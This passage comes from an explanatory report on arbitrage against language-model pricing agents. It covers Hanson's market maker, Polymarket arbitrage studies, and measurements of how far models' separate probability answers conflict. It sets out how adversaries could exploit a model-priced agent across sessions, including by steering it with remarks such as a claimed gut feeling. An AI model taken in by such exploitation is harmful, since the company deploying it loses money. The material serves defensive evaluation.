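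The trial judge found that B2C2's programmer never considered it a real possibility that anyone would trade at the fallback price. Someone who designs a program to exploit other people's mistakes would be in a weaker legal position. The court's reasoning also doesn't apply straightforwardly to language models, which can give different answers to the same question.

### Hanson's pricing rule

Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, describes a pricing method that removes the profit from round trips. The economist Robin Hanson designed it for an automated market maker, a program that is always ready to buy or sell bets on a set of outcomes. Its prices depend on a running total of what it has sold. The usual version uses this cost function:

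C(q) = b ln Σᵢ exp(qᵢ/b)

Here qᵢ is the number of contracts sold on outcome i, minus any bought back, and each contract pays $1 if that outcome happens. The operator chooses b, and a larger b makes prices move less with each trade. Under the rule in *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016), a customer pays C(after) − C(before), or receives money if the difference is negative.

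Suppose the outcomes are "late" and "on time", b is 100 and the market maker has sold nothing. C starts at 100 ln 2, or about $69.31. If a customer buys 50 "late" contracts, C rises to about $97.41, and the customer pays the difference, which is $28.09 when calculated from the unrounded values. If the customer instead bought five lots of ten, the first lot would cost $5.12 and the last $6.11, but the total would still be $28.09. Selling all 50 back would return the same amount, whether in one trade or in many.

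This is because the intermediate values of C cancel. If C goes from C₀ to C₁ to C₂, the customer pays (C₁ − C₀) + (C₂ − C₁), which equals C₂ − C₀. The same happens over any number of trades. In a round trip where no one else trades in between, C ends where it began and the total is zero. If others trade in between, the adversary may gain or lose as the price moves, but the amount the market maker collects from everyone still depends only on its final totals.

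The price of a very small purchase is the slope of the cost function, as *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (2012) explains. For outcome i, the slope is

pᵢ = exp(qᵢ/b) / Σⱼ exp(qⱼ/b)

These prices always add up to 1, so they are always coherent. In the example, the first 50 contracts raise the price of "late" from 50 to 62 cents, and another 50 raise it by slightly less, to 73 cents. This doesn't contradict Huberman and Stanzl's theorem, which covers rules where the price change depends only on the size of each trade. Under Hanson's rule, it also depends on what the market maker has already sold. The safe model in Lee likewise calculates prices from a running total.

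Hanson's rule also limits the market maker's loss. If outcome i happens, the market maker pays out qᵢ, having collected C(q) − C(0). Its loss is therefore

qᵢ − C(q) + C(0)

The sum inside C(q) includes exp(qᵢ/b), and all its other terms are positive, so C(q) is always greater than qᵢ. The loss is therefore less than C(0), which is b ln n when there are n outcomes. With two outcomes and b = 100, that limit is about $69.3, however many contracts customers buy.

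### What Hanson's rule doesn't prevent

A better-informed customer can still take almost all of that $69.3. Suppose a haulier knows that its truck has broken down and buys 1,000 "late" contracts. They cost $930.69 and pay $1,000, for a profit of $69.31. The haulier makes one purchase and waits for the result, without a round trip. Hanson (2007) notes in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* that customers can't extract unlimited profits from such a market maker. The market maker also raises the price as they buy, on the assumption that their purchases show it was too low.

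The sponsor of a prediction market may be happy to pay for this information. A freight company that sells cover needs to make a profit, so it would have to add a margin. The limit also applies to each market separately, so if the company ran a new market for each of 1,000 loads, informed customers could take nearly $69,310 in total.

The maximum loss also depends on the starting price. If the company starts "late" at 30 percent, it can lose at most $120.40 if the load is late and $35.67 if it is on time. Weighted by the company's own probabilities, these maximum losses average $61.09. Hanson gives the general formula for this average as b times the entropy (a standard measure of uncertainty) of the starting probabilities.

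A company that sells $1,000 contracts would also need a much larger b. With b = 100 and even starting odds, the first such contract would cost about $931. With b = 10,000 it would cost $512, but the company could lose up to $6,931 on each load.

The guarantees also depend on calculating prices exactly. Thirty yes-or-no questions have more than a billion combinations of answers, so the market maker may have to approximate its prices, and Hanson warns that this could turn it back into a money pump. An adversary who noticed a pattern in the errors could bet against the approximate prices and cancel the risk with other bets. The same danger would arise if a company had a language model estimate the prices instead of calculating them from the formula.

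An adversary can exploit separate sessions if each keeps its own running total of contracts sold. Suppose one session has sold nothing and charges 50 cents for "late", while another has sold 50 contracts to honest customers and charges 62 cents. An adversary who buys 25 contracts from the first session and sells them to the second makes a risk-free profit of $1.53. Each session follows Hanson's rule exactly, but the company needs a single running total for all of them.

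## Finding and collecting the profit: arbitrage across prediction markets

An adversary has to find a conflict before profiting from it. If there are only two quotes for late-delivery cover, the adversary can find a conflict by adding them. A company that sells contracts on hundreds of loads, roads and ports gives the adversary many more contracts to check. The adversary then has to complete every trade and wait for payment. Prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events, have public records that show how much profit is left after these steps.

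### The size of the search

A set of n yes-or-no questions can have up to 2^n joint outcomes, which is about a million for 20 questions and a trillion for 40. To confirm that its price list is coherent, a company has to find one set of probabilities for these outcomes that produces every price. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou studied this problem in *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (1988) for statements such as "the road is open or the ferry is running". According to *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019), they showed that the problem is NP-complete, even for some kinds of statements whose ordinary logical consistency is easy to check.

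A correct solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to verify. For example, a coherent list of n prices can always be explained by assigning probabilities to at most n + 1 outcomes, which fit in a short table. Most computer scientists believe that the time needed to find that table grows extremely fast with n in the worst cases, whatever method is used.

Small groups of prices are much easier to check. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, points out that for groups of a fixed size, the work grows only as a power of the number of claims. A company with 1,000 contracts has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, each with at most eight outcomes, and a computer can check them all.

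But this would miss some conflicts. Suppose a ship is certain to dock on one of the next ten days, and the agent sells a $1,000 arrival contract for each day at $90. A company that checked every group of nine or fewer contracts would find no conflict, because any nine of the prices are compatible if the ship has a 19 percent chance of docking on the remaining day. But all ten contracts together cost $900, and one of them must pay $1,000.

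The adversary has a much easier job than the company, because it has to find only one conflict, while the company has to exclude them all. The adversary can also choose where to look. Anyone who knows that a ship docks only once can ask for the ten quotes and add them up, without examining the rest of the price list.

The company could avoid the check by calculating every price from one set of probabilities, as Hanson's market maker does, but that calculation can be even harder. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (Chen, Fortnow and colleagues, 2008) shows that it is #P-hard even when customers may place only limited kinds of bets. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to an NP-complete one.

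These results concern the worst case, and real price lists may be easier. Kroer, Dudík and colleagues (2016), in *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming*, tested a method for removing arbitrage on bets from the 2010 American college basketball tournament, which had 2^63 possible outcomes. Standard optimisation software was able to handle the problem.

### Traders with limited computing power

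Since no real adversary can search every combination, a company might settle for prices that are safe from adversaries with limited computing power. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) develops a theory of such prices for mathematical statements. Each day, a reasoner sets prices for shares that pay $1 if a statement is true, and traders buy and sell at those prices. Meanwhile, a separate process slowly produces proofs. The time each trader takes to compute its orders for day n can grow no faster than a fixed power of n.

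A trader exploits the prices if its possible losses stay within some limit while its possible gains grow without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader who buys ten shares in one statement at 20 cents each and ten in another at 30 cents each, for a total of $5. A proof then shows that at least one of the statements is true. The shares are now worth at least $10, even if nobody ever learns which statement it is. A trader who could keep buying at those prices would exploit the reasoner.

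The main theorem is that a computer can produce prices that no such trader can exploit. Roughly, the method simulates traders and chooses prices that leave them almost nothing to gain. The prices also become coherent in the limit.

The theorem rules out only unlimited profits, so a trader could still make a large but finite profit at a company's expense before the prices improve. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical, and it has poor guarantees about how quickly the prices become reasonable.

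Dragonevskiy instead limits how many claims a trader can combine. At the same prices, an adversary who can combine only nine of the ship contracts has no guaranteed profit, while one who can combine all ten is sure of $100. The stake on each contract is the $1,000 it can pay out, so the ten stakes total $10,000 and the guaranteed profit is 1 cent per dollar staked.

### What prediction markets have in common with separate sessions

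Most of the evidence about real profits comes from Polymarket, a prediction market that records its trades on a public blockchain. For each question, traders can buy a YES contract, which pays $1 if the event happens, or a NO contract, which pays $1 if it doesn't. Anyone can deposit $1 to create one of each, or hand in one of each to get $1 back.

Related questions often have separate prices. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (Cheng, Yang and Zou, 2026) reports that a single professional basketball game can have about 45 markets, each with its own list of offers to buy and sell. When a trade changes the price in one market, prices in the others don't automatically adjust. In this respect the markets resemble the freight company's sessions.

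Unlike a freight agent's quotes, the offers on Polymarket come from many independent traders, who share any losses. Each offer covers a limited number of contracts, and traders can withdraw their offers when they see the price moving. A freight agent's losses all fall on one company, and the agent might repeat the same quote in every new session. The market records are therefore better evidence of how adversaries find and collect profits than of how much a company would lose.

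### Searching Polymarket with a language model

In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025) searched Polymarket questions resolved between April 2024 and April 2025 for two kinds of arbitrage. Rebalancing arbitrage is possible when the YES prices of all the possible answers in one market don't add up to $1. Combinatorial arbitrage exploits inconsistent prices between different markets.

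For example, suppose traders can bet on which of two parties will win a state in one market and on the margin of victory in another. A trader could pay 55 cents for YES on a Democratic win in the first market and a total of 41 cents for YES on every possible Republican margin in the second. One of these contracts has to pay out, so the trader gets $1 for 96 cents.

A trader has to understand what the questions mean to spot this. Saguillo and colleagues grouped markets by topic and closing date, then gave pairs of them to a 32-billion-parameter version of the language model DeepSeek-R1 and had it list every combination of answers that could be true together. If some combinations were missing, the markets were linked. Because the model handled long lists badly, the researchers reduced each market to its four most heavily traded answers and a fifth for everything else.

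The largest group consisted of 305 political markets that closed on the day of the 2024 US election.

| Stage of the search | Pairs of markets |
|---|---|
| All possible pairs | 46,360 |
| Pairs the model considered linked | 1,576 |
| Pairs that passed an automatic check for a strict link | 374 |
| Pairs confirmed by hand | 13 |

Some of the counts behind these figures are inconsistent. The automatic check passed only four pairs in which both markets had several answers, but the researchers report confirming 11 such pairs from the same list. Most of the rejected pairs had a looser connection, such as winning a swing state and winning the presidency. The model also confused different contests, such as the popular vote and the electoral college.

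The search may well have missed some conflicts. The model gave no usable answer for 4,727 pairs, and the study doesn't report a manual check of the 40,057 pairs classified as unrelated. The strict definition also requires two sets of answers to come true together, so it leaves out one-way links, such as a team having to win its semi-final to win the final.

Saguillo and colleagues estimate that traders made $39.6 million from arbitrage. About $10.6 million came from buying or selling both YES and NO on the same question, and about $29 million came from conflicts among the answers in one market. Conflicts between markets produced about $95,000, or 0.24 percent of the total. The $95,000 is the sum of the profits listed for four pairs of markets, although Saguillo and colleagues state that traders exploited five.

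Conflicts between markets are the closest match to conflicts between an agent's sessions, but the 0.24 percent figure offers only limited reassurance, because the search confirmed links between markets for just one election and those links offered little profit. One pair, which combined the question of who would win the popular vote with the question of whether the popular-vote winner would become president, offered 6,630 opportunities. Across the linked pairs, however, so few contracts were available that the most a trader could have made from an opportunity averaged only about $100.

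Adversaries can now automate more of this search because current language models are far stronger than the one Saguillo and colleagues used. *Agentic AI for Clustering and Relationship Discovery in Prediction Markets* (2025) describes a system that reads the wording of contracts and maps the relationships between them. The correlation between linked markets' price changes over three-hour intervals was a modest 0.071 higher than for comparison markets on the same topic. This doesn't show that anyone could have profited from the links.

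### Conflicts that traders can turn into cash

Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, distinguish a theoretical conflict from one that a trader can turn into cash before the event is settled. The distinction relies on an equivalence between NO and YES contracts. If exactly one of three candidates, A, B and C, will win, a trader who holds NO on A and NO on B ends up with the same amount as one who holds $1 and YES on C.

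| Winner | NO on A and NO on B | $1 and YES on C |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1 | $1 |
| B | $1 | $1 |
| C | $2 | $2 |

The same holds for any number of candidates. A NO contract is worth $1 minus the matching YES contract, so NO on each of k candidates is worth k dollars minus YES on those k. Exactly one candidate wins, so YES on those k is worth $1 minus YES on all the others. NO on each of the k candidates is therefore worth k − 1 dollars plus YES on all the others.

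Polymarket lets traders hand in the NO contracts and immediately receive the cash and the remaining YES contracts, but they can't do the reverse. Suppose NO on A costs 70 cents and NO on B costs 75 cents. A trader buys both for $1.45, converts them into $1 and YES on C, and sells that contract for 48 cents. The trader makes 3 cents within seconds and can use the money again.

Now suppose YES contracts on A, B and C cost 30, 25 and 42 cents. Buying all three for 97 cents also guarantees a profit of 3 cents, but the trader has to wait for the result, which could take months.

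Gebele and colleagues reconstructed the offers available on Polymarket during sampled hours in April and May 2026. After fees, they found 2,098 episodes with a profitable conflict on the side that traders couldn't convert and only 36 on the side that they could. In data from before the conversion tool existed, conflicts were about equally common on both sides. This fits the idea that traders quickly remove conflicts on the side they can convert and leave many of those on the other side, but it doesn't prove it, because the market also changed in other ways between the two periods.

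Gebele and colleagues used 259 million trades from the newer system and about 53,000 from the older one to measure actual profits. Traders made an estimated $1.086 million from strategies that used the conversion tool and locked in only about $32,000 by buying complete sets of contracts and waiting, for a total of $1.12 million. The researchers left out 75 conversions that made $382,000 within seven minutes, because these looked more like coordinated transfers than ordinary arbitrage.

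The median profit from a conversion also shrank, from about $1 until July 2024 to about 20 cents in late 2024 and 2025, and about 8 cents by early 2026. Growing competition would explain this, although changes in the mix of markets may have contributed. A freight company couldn't count on such competition to protect it, because adversaries competing for its mispriced contracts would still be taking its money.

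### Why the two totals differ

The estimates of $39.6 million and $1.12 million measure different things. Saguillo and colleagues counted purchases as arbitrage if the same account made them within about an hour of each other. If a trader buys YES for 40 cents and then, after some news, buys NO on the same question for 50 cents, holding both guarantees a 10-cent profit. But the trader might have lost money if the news had gone the other way, so the trader may have gambled successfully and then locked in the gain.

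Gebele and colleagues counted a conversion only if the trader had acquired the necessary contracts in the previous ten seconds or so. They counted traders who waited for the result only if those traders had bought a complete set of contracts within ten minutes. Saguillo and colleagues counted traders even if they left out unlikely answers, and estimated what the missing contracts would have cost.

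Gebele and colleagues also excluded conflicts between YES and NO on the same question, which make up $10.6 million of the larger estimate. Polymarket treats an offer to buy YES at 40 cents as an offer to sell NO at 60 cents, so the two sets of offers should always match. In a week of data from May 2026, they matched except for 20 isolated errors that appeared to come from the data feed.

For the period that Saguillo and colleagues studied, the stricter method gives a profit of $291,424, about a hundredth of the $29 million they attributed to conflicts among the answers in one market. The smaller figure is a better guide to what an adversary could have collected with little risk, because the larger one may include many trades that exposed the trader to a loss for part of the hour. Neither figure shows how much traders could make from links between separate markets, since Gebele and colleagues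 didn't study those.

### Sixteen seconds in a basketball game

Cheng and colleagues did study such links, using offers instead of completed trades. A team that wins by at least two points has also won the game, so a contract on the larger win should never cost more than a contract on any win. The freight company faces the same constraint if it sells cover for late loads and for loads more than two hours late.

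Suppose the contract on a win costs 60 cents and the contract against a win by two or more points costs 39 cents. A trader who buys both pays 99 cents. If the team loses or wins by at least two, exactly one contract pays $1. If the team wins by one point, both pay and the trader receives $2.

The researchers recorded offers for 173 games in February and March 2026. Among 8.59 million combined states of the two kinds of market, they found 290 episodes in which a trader could have made a sure profit. All but 11 occurred during play, mostly near the end of a game, when one basket can change the odds sharply. The median episode lasted 16 seconds and offered a return of 1.01 percent. None produced the $2 payout.

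A trader with $100 to spend on each episode would have made $559.59 in total, or a little over $3 per game. In 76.9 percent of the episodes, there weren't enough contracts on offer to spend the $100, and the average amount available was about 15 pairs, which earn about 15 cents at the median return.

The study probably missed some conflicts that faster traders might have found, because the researchers could check each market only every four or five seconds. But the episodes Cheng and colleagues recorded suggest that traders in busy markets leave very little of this profit uncollected.

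### What stands between a conflict and a profit

Traders on Polymarket have to make each purchase separately, so one may succeed and the next fail. Suppose a pair of contracts offers a profit of 3 cents, but if the second price moves too soon, the trader has to sell the first contract at a loss of 5 cents. The trade is profitable on average only if both purchases succeed more than 62.5 percent of the time. Because of this risk, Saguillo and colleagues measured only opportunities worth at least 5 cents per dollar.

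A company that keeps its quotes open removes this risk for the adversary, who can collect both late-delivery quotes before accepting either.

The shortage of contracts also matters less when the counterparty is an agent. In the basketball markets, a trader could buy about 15 pairs before the offers ran out. A freight agent that sells cover to anyone who asks may have no such limit, and if it refused to sell more in one session, an adversary could start another.

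Waiting for payment is a cost even when the outcome is almost certain. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, give the example of a Polymarket question on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months, NO traded at about 96 cents. A buyer would earn about 4.2 percent, but only after locking up the money for most of the year, so the price could be that low even if every trader was sure of the answer.

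They describe such a price as the probability of being paid multiplied by a discount for the wait. From contracts whose outcomes seemed nearly certain, they estimate that traders required an average return of 3 to 7 percent a year, depending on the method. Remaining doubt about the outcomes may have raised these estimates. The candidates' YES contracts, at 97 cents for a guaranteed dollar, would return 3.1 percent. That return is attractive if the result is due next month but barely worthwhile if it is a year away.

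Letting traders convert contracts reduces this discount because it frees most of their money early. Suppose a single contract that is almost certain to pay trades 4 cents below $1 because of the wait. In an event with eight candidates, seven of whom have almost no chance, a trader can convert NO on those seven into $6 and one YES contract. Only the last dollar stays locked up, so the 4-cent discount is spread over seven contracts, at about 0.6 cents each. Paying interest on the locked money should also reduce the discount. Prices on Kalshi, a competing platform that pays interest, stayed closer to $1 than Polymarket's, although the two platforms differ in other ways.

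The same claim can stay at different prices on different platforms for a long time because arbitrage locks up capital. A trader who buys YES on one platform and NO on another can't exchange the pair for $1 early and has to hold both until the result. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, matched contracts across ten platforms and found that about 6 percent of events were listed on more than one at the same time. Prices for equivalent contracts differed by 2 to 4 percent on average, even after trading costs.

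The trader also has to be sure that the contracts are equivalent. Kalshi and Polymarket both offered contracts on New York City's highest temperature, but Kalshi used readings from Central Park and Polymarket from LaGuardia Airport. On a day when the two readings differed, a trader who had bought opposite sides on the two markets could have lost both bets.

Late-delivery cover gives the freight company little protection of this kind. It pays out within days, so an adversary's money is tied up only briefly, and a single company normally settles all its contracts from the same delivery record.

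Fees can remove a small profit. Polymarket charged no fees on the basketball markets, where the median opportunity was worth about 1 cent for each pair of contracts. A fee of half a cent per contract would have taken all of that profit. The same fee would cost the buyer of the two late-delivery contracts $10 and leave a profit of $40.

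## How far language models' separate answers conflict

Traders on Polymarket profit from conflicts between other traders' prices. A freight agent's prices would come from a language model, so an adversary's opportunity depends on how much the model's separate answers conflict. Researchers can measure that conflict before the agent receives any loads.

### Fourteen questions in fourteen sessions

Andrews and Sarkar measured how far a language model's separate answers conflict by asking it about stock returns. They chose 50 dates between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each date, for a total of 100 "stock-days". For each stock-day, they showed the model the stock's last 60 daily returns and asked about the next day's return. They divided returns into four ranges: a large fall, a small fall, a small rise and a large rise. A rise or fall counted as large if it exceeded one standard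 deviation, a common measure of how much returns vary.

Four ranges allow 14 different claims, such as "a large fall", "anything but a large fall" and "a small fall or a small rise". Each question had its own session, as each of the freight company's customers did. Andrews and Sarkar then computed the guaranteed profit on each set of 14 answers.

For GPT-OSS-120B, a model that OpenAI released in August 2025, the guaranteed profit averaged 0.0021 per unit staked, or $2.10 on stakes of $1,000. It varied widely across the 100 stock-days, reaching at least 0.1 percent on 48 of them, at least 0.5 percent on 15 and at least 1 percent on 6. An adversary could trade only on those six. Rounding doesn't explain the conflicts, since the model gave its answers to four decimal places and rounding at that precision could account for a profit of at most 0.00005.

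The other 14 models all had higher averages, up to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2. A freight company whose prices conflicted that much would have to add a margin as large as the adversary's guaranteed profit to remove it, or about $200 on every $1,000 contract. Late-delivery cover that should cost $300 would then cost $500, and few customers would buy it.

The 15 models included some of the strongest available in mid-2026, such as Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. None had a lower average than GPT-OSS-120B, so a company can't assume that the most capable model will give the most consistent prices. However, Andrews and Sarkar chose GPT-OSS-120B as their main model partly because it had looked unusually coherent in early tests on other data.

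The models' accuracy varied much less than the profit an adversary could guarantee from them. The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. The 15 models scored between 0.1966 and 0.2157, while the guaranteed profits differed by a factor of nearly 100. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean the same order on both measures. But a company that compared models only on accuracy would see small differences and could easily choose one that is far more exposed to an adversary.

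### What made the conflicts larger or smaller

Of the study's 365,100 answers, 345,500 came from GPT-OSS-120B. The results on what changes the amount of conflict therefore describe one model.

Closely linked claims conflicted more. In one test, the model received the returns of two stocks and gave probabilities for the ranges of each stock's return and for all 16 combinations of those ranges. Including the combinations raised the average guaranteed profit by 0.0024, more than doubling it.

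Extra claims cannot reduce the guaranteed profit, because the adversary can ignore them. Andrews and Sarkar therefore also compared sets of equal size, with eight claims each. In the linked sets, some of the combined claims had to add up to one of the single claims. In freight terms, "the truck is late and the ferry sails" and "the truck is late and the ferry is cancelled" must add up to "the truck is late". The other sets contained no such complete sum. The guaranteed profit was higher for the linked sets, by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days of the same stock.

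More information sometimes increased the conflicts. They shrank when the prompt listed how often past returns had fallen in each range, but grew considerably when it instructed the model to count the returns itself and adjust from there. Naming the company increased them a little, and adding a news headline increased them a lot, even though every session about that stock-day saw the same headline. This is plausibly because the model had to judge anew in each session how much the news mattered. If so, a freight agent's prices would conflict most just after news of a port strike, when many customers want cover.

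Andrews and Sarkar also tested seven remarks from the person asking, and at least six of them increased the conflicts. The largest increases came when the person said they felt optimistic about the stock, or that they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of 70 percent. Even mentioning a morning coffee or a phone battery at 70 percent had an effect. The worst remarks increased the guaranteed profit about tenfold, to roughly 2 cents per dollar staked.

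Each of these tests used the same remark in every session. An adversary could instead mention a gut feeling of 20 percent when buying a contract and 70 percent when selling it back. If the agent moved towards the number it was given each time, the gap between its two prices would widen, but Andrews and Sarkar didn't test this.

Asking all 14 questions in one query cut the guaranteed profit to about the level that rounding would produce, but an adversary would have no reason to ask them that way. Asking about a claim and its opposite together also reduced the conflicts, while pairing largely unrelated claims made them worse.

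Averaging five answers to each question reduced the conflicts only modestly, because 95 percent of the questions got the same answer all five times. The conflicts came mainly from stable differences between questions rather than chance, so an adversary can record a price and expect to get the same one later.

The models' answers conflicted more about distant events than about the next day's returns. For a single trading day two, five or ten years ahead, the average guaranteed profit was between 0.0070 and 0.0080, more than three times the next-day figure.

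### Separate chats and a single chat

*From Prompts to Posteriors* compares separate sessions with a single conversation on questions about politics, markets and technology. It tests three requirements, with ten sets of questions for each:

- Two wordings of the same question should get the same probability.
- The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1.
- A stricter claim should never be more likely than a looser one. Each set here had six thresholds, such as Russia controlling at least 70, 75 or 80 percent of Ukraine's Donbas region.

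The three models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B. When each question had its own chat, almost every combination of model and requirement produced a conflict in more than half the sets. All three models improved when the questions followed one another in a single chat. Gemini's conflict rate fell to 10 percent, and Gemma had a conflict in one of the 30 sets.

Gemini gave the following answers in separate chats. The last column applies the measure of guaranteed profit to each pair.

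| First question | Answer | Second question | Answer | Guaranteed profit per dollar staked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will China blockade or quarantine Taiwan by September 2026? | 35 percent | Will China not do so? | 88 percent | 11.5 cents |
| Will Russia control at least 70 percent of Donbas? | 60 percent | Will it control at least 75 percent? | 80 percent | 10 cents |
| Will an India–Pakistan conflict cause at least 1,000 deaths? | 3 percent | Will the death toll reach four figures? | 10 percent | 3.5 cents |

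If an agent traded at the Taiwan prices, an adversary could sell it $1,000 contracts on both answers for $1,230 and pay out $1,000.

The conflicts in these examples are large, but the overall rates count conflicts of any size. Some of the reworded questions also differ slightly in meaning. One pair asks whether Nvidia's shares will close below $100 and whether they will dip under $100. The shares could dip under $100 during the day and close above it, so a higher probability for the dip would be correct. These differences may inflate the rate for separate chats, but they don't explain why the same questions caused fewer conflicts in a single chat.

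How far a model's answers conflict also depends on how a company obtains the probabilities. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked models separate questions about the correct label for a text, such as whether one statement contradicts another. They tested 480 pairs of a claim and its negation on Jev, the commercial model that returns probabilities, and on Qwen3.8-27B. The sum of Jev's two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. For Qwen, the average difference was 0.122 when the model wrote out its probabilities, and 0.293 when Li and colleagues calculated them from how likely it was to begin its answer with "yes" or "no".

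The guaranteed profit on such a pair is half the gap between the sum of the two probabilities and 1, or about 3, 6 and 15 cents per dollar. Stronger models may handle negation better. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its opposite summed to almost exactly 1.

Smaller specialised models are far from that standard. In *JevBench*, Feng (2026) tested 21 openly available models that return probabilities for fixed answers, using questions from 12 fields of work. On questions and their opposites, no model scored above 32.5 out of 100, even though Feng allowed an error of up to 0.05.

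### An attempt to repair the forecasts

Since models do better when they see related questions together, a company's software could ask the model the related questions before giving a quote. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this idea in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They wrote ten rules for forecasts of related events and applied them to models that are now old, including GPT-4o and o1-mini.

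Their measure is the largest profit an adversary could guarantee by trading with a market maker that follows Hanson's rule and uses the forecasts as its opening prices. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.6. The adversary's best trades move the two prices to about 0.45 and 0.55, where they add up to 1, and earn about 0.01. If the prices were fixed, the adversary could guarantee a profit of 0.05 per unit staked. The results of the two measures therefore can't be compared directly.

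The market-maker measure also gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.90, which misses 1 by a similar amount, but they would earn the adversary about 0.057 by the formula in Paleka and colleagues.

Paleka and colleagues counted answers as conflicting when this profit reached 0.01. On questions from forecasting websites, o1-mini's answers conflicted in 58 percent of tests that paired an event with its opposite and in 56 percent of tests that worded the same question in two ways. They conflicted in 27 percent of tests in which one event implied another and only the order of the probabilities mattered.

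Their program repairs a forecast by generating a related question, getting the model's answers to both questions, and working out the adversary's best trades. It then returns the price those trades would leave. In the example, it would replace 0.5 with 0.45. When they ran the program on GPT-4o-mini, it reduced conflicts under the rules it used, and repeating the process reduced them further. It didn't reliably reduce conflicts under other rules or make the forecasts more accurate.

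Some conflicts can survive the program's rule. Suppose three wordings of a question get 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The program answers the first by comparing it with the second, which gives about 0.55, and answers the second by comparing it with the third, which gives about 0.65. An adversary who asks for both prices still finds a gap of about 0.10.

Later researchers had more success by training the model. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that training an eight-billion-parameter model on the outcomes of forecasting questions reduced violations of Paleka and colleagues' rules by 15 percent on their measure. Violations fell by 33 percent for reworded questions and by 75 percent for the rule about two events both happening, but increased for the rule about negation.

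Better calibration alone may not reduce conflicts between a model's answers. A model is calibrated if events to which it gives a 30 percent chance happen about 30 percent of the time. According to *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, common methods for reducing calibration error left logical conflicts unchanged.

### From measured conflict to lost money

None of these researchers traded against the models at the probabilities the models gave. If a company built an agent whose software set each price by multiplying the model's probability by the contract's payout, the measured conflicts would appear directly in the agent's prices. The measurements may be less informative about an agent that decides for itself which trades to accept.

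Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for probabilities on open forecasting questions. They then showed each model the market's odds and asked it to bet. Under the best conditions, 79 percent of a model's bets were on the side its own probability favoured, and the GPT models often bet against their own probabilities more than half the time. Each model mostly chose the same side under two different betting goals, so the bets weren't random. An adversary would need to learn which trades such an agent accepts, and the agent's stated probabilities would be a poor guide.

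The total loss also depends on how much the agent is willing to trade. At 0.0021 per dollar, an adversary would earn $21 on stakes of $10,000 and $21,000 on stakes of $10 million. The results in Andrews and Sarkar are rates, so they don't measure how much an agent would sell before somebody noticed.

Their measure also lets the adversary both buy and sell, whereas a freight company that only sells cover is exposed only when its prices add up to too little. When Li and colleagues asked Jev separately about each of three labels, exactly one of which applied, its probabilities tended to add up to too much, with an average total of 1.14. A company that set its prices this way would charge $1,140 for a set of contracts that pays $1,000. It might lose customers, but an adversary who could only buy would gain nothing from buying the set.

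A seller would be at much greater risk if it set prices using Qwen's probabilities based on the first word of its answer. These probabilities for a claim and its negation totalled only about 0.74 on average, so an adversary could often bet on both for roughly $740 and be certain to collect $1,000. In 196 of the 480 pairs, the model put both the claim and its negation below 50 percent. To estimate its exposure, a company therefore needs to know the direction of the errors as well as their size.

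An agent can lose money even when its prices are coherent, like the agent that was too sure of Monday arrivals. Feng included a program that ignored the question and gave every possible answer the same probability. It scored 89.4 for coherence, while the 21 real models scored between 56.5 and 83.9. Overconfidence can also produce a low conflict score. Dragonevskiy found almost no measured conflict in a seven-billion-parameter model that was nearly certain of most of its answers.

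Conversely, prices can be perfectly calibrated and still conflict, as an example from Kato shows. In freight terms, suppose half of all loads are late and the agent always knows which ones, so it prices $1,000 of late-delivery cover at $1,000 for those loads and at nothing for the rest. But it always charges $500 for the opposite contract, which pays $1,000 if the load is on time. Both kinds of price are perfectly calibrated, since the late-delivery prices always match the outcome and half the loads priced at $500 do arrive on time. Yet the two prices for each load total either $1,500 or $500, while the two contracts together always pay $1,000, so an adversary who can buy and sell makes $500 per load.

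Coherence and accuracy often improve together, as they did across Andrews and Sarkar's 15 models. Paleka and colleagues found a less regular pattern. For a rule about conditional probabilities, the correlation between conflicts and forecasting errors was 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. For the negation rule, it was 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second. A low conflict score on one rule is therefore weak evidence of good forecasts.

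Andrews and Sarkar caution that their results may not apply outside stock returns. A freight agent could contradict itself more, because customers describe the same event in their own words and different sessions may look up different records. It could contradict itself less if every session starts from the same table of late-delivery rates, since giving GPT-OSS-120B the past frequencies reduced its conflicts. The other studies also found conflicting answers about world events and in text classification, but the size of the conflicts varied too much with the model and the format for any single figure to apply to freight prices.

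A company would have to measure how far its own agent's answers conflict. This need not be expensive, since Li and colleagues paid less than eight cents for 3,360 answers from Jev.

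## Language-model agents facing counterparties who seek profit

Conflicting answers cost a company money only when somebody trades on them. In several recent experiments, language-model agents bargained, ran shops or handled refunds while the people or programs they dealt with tried to profit from them. The agents often lost, but seldom because their commitments conflicted.

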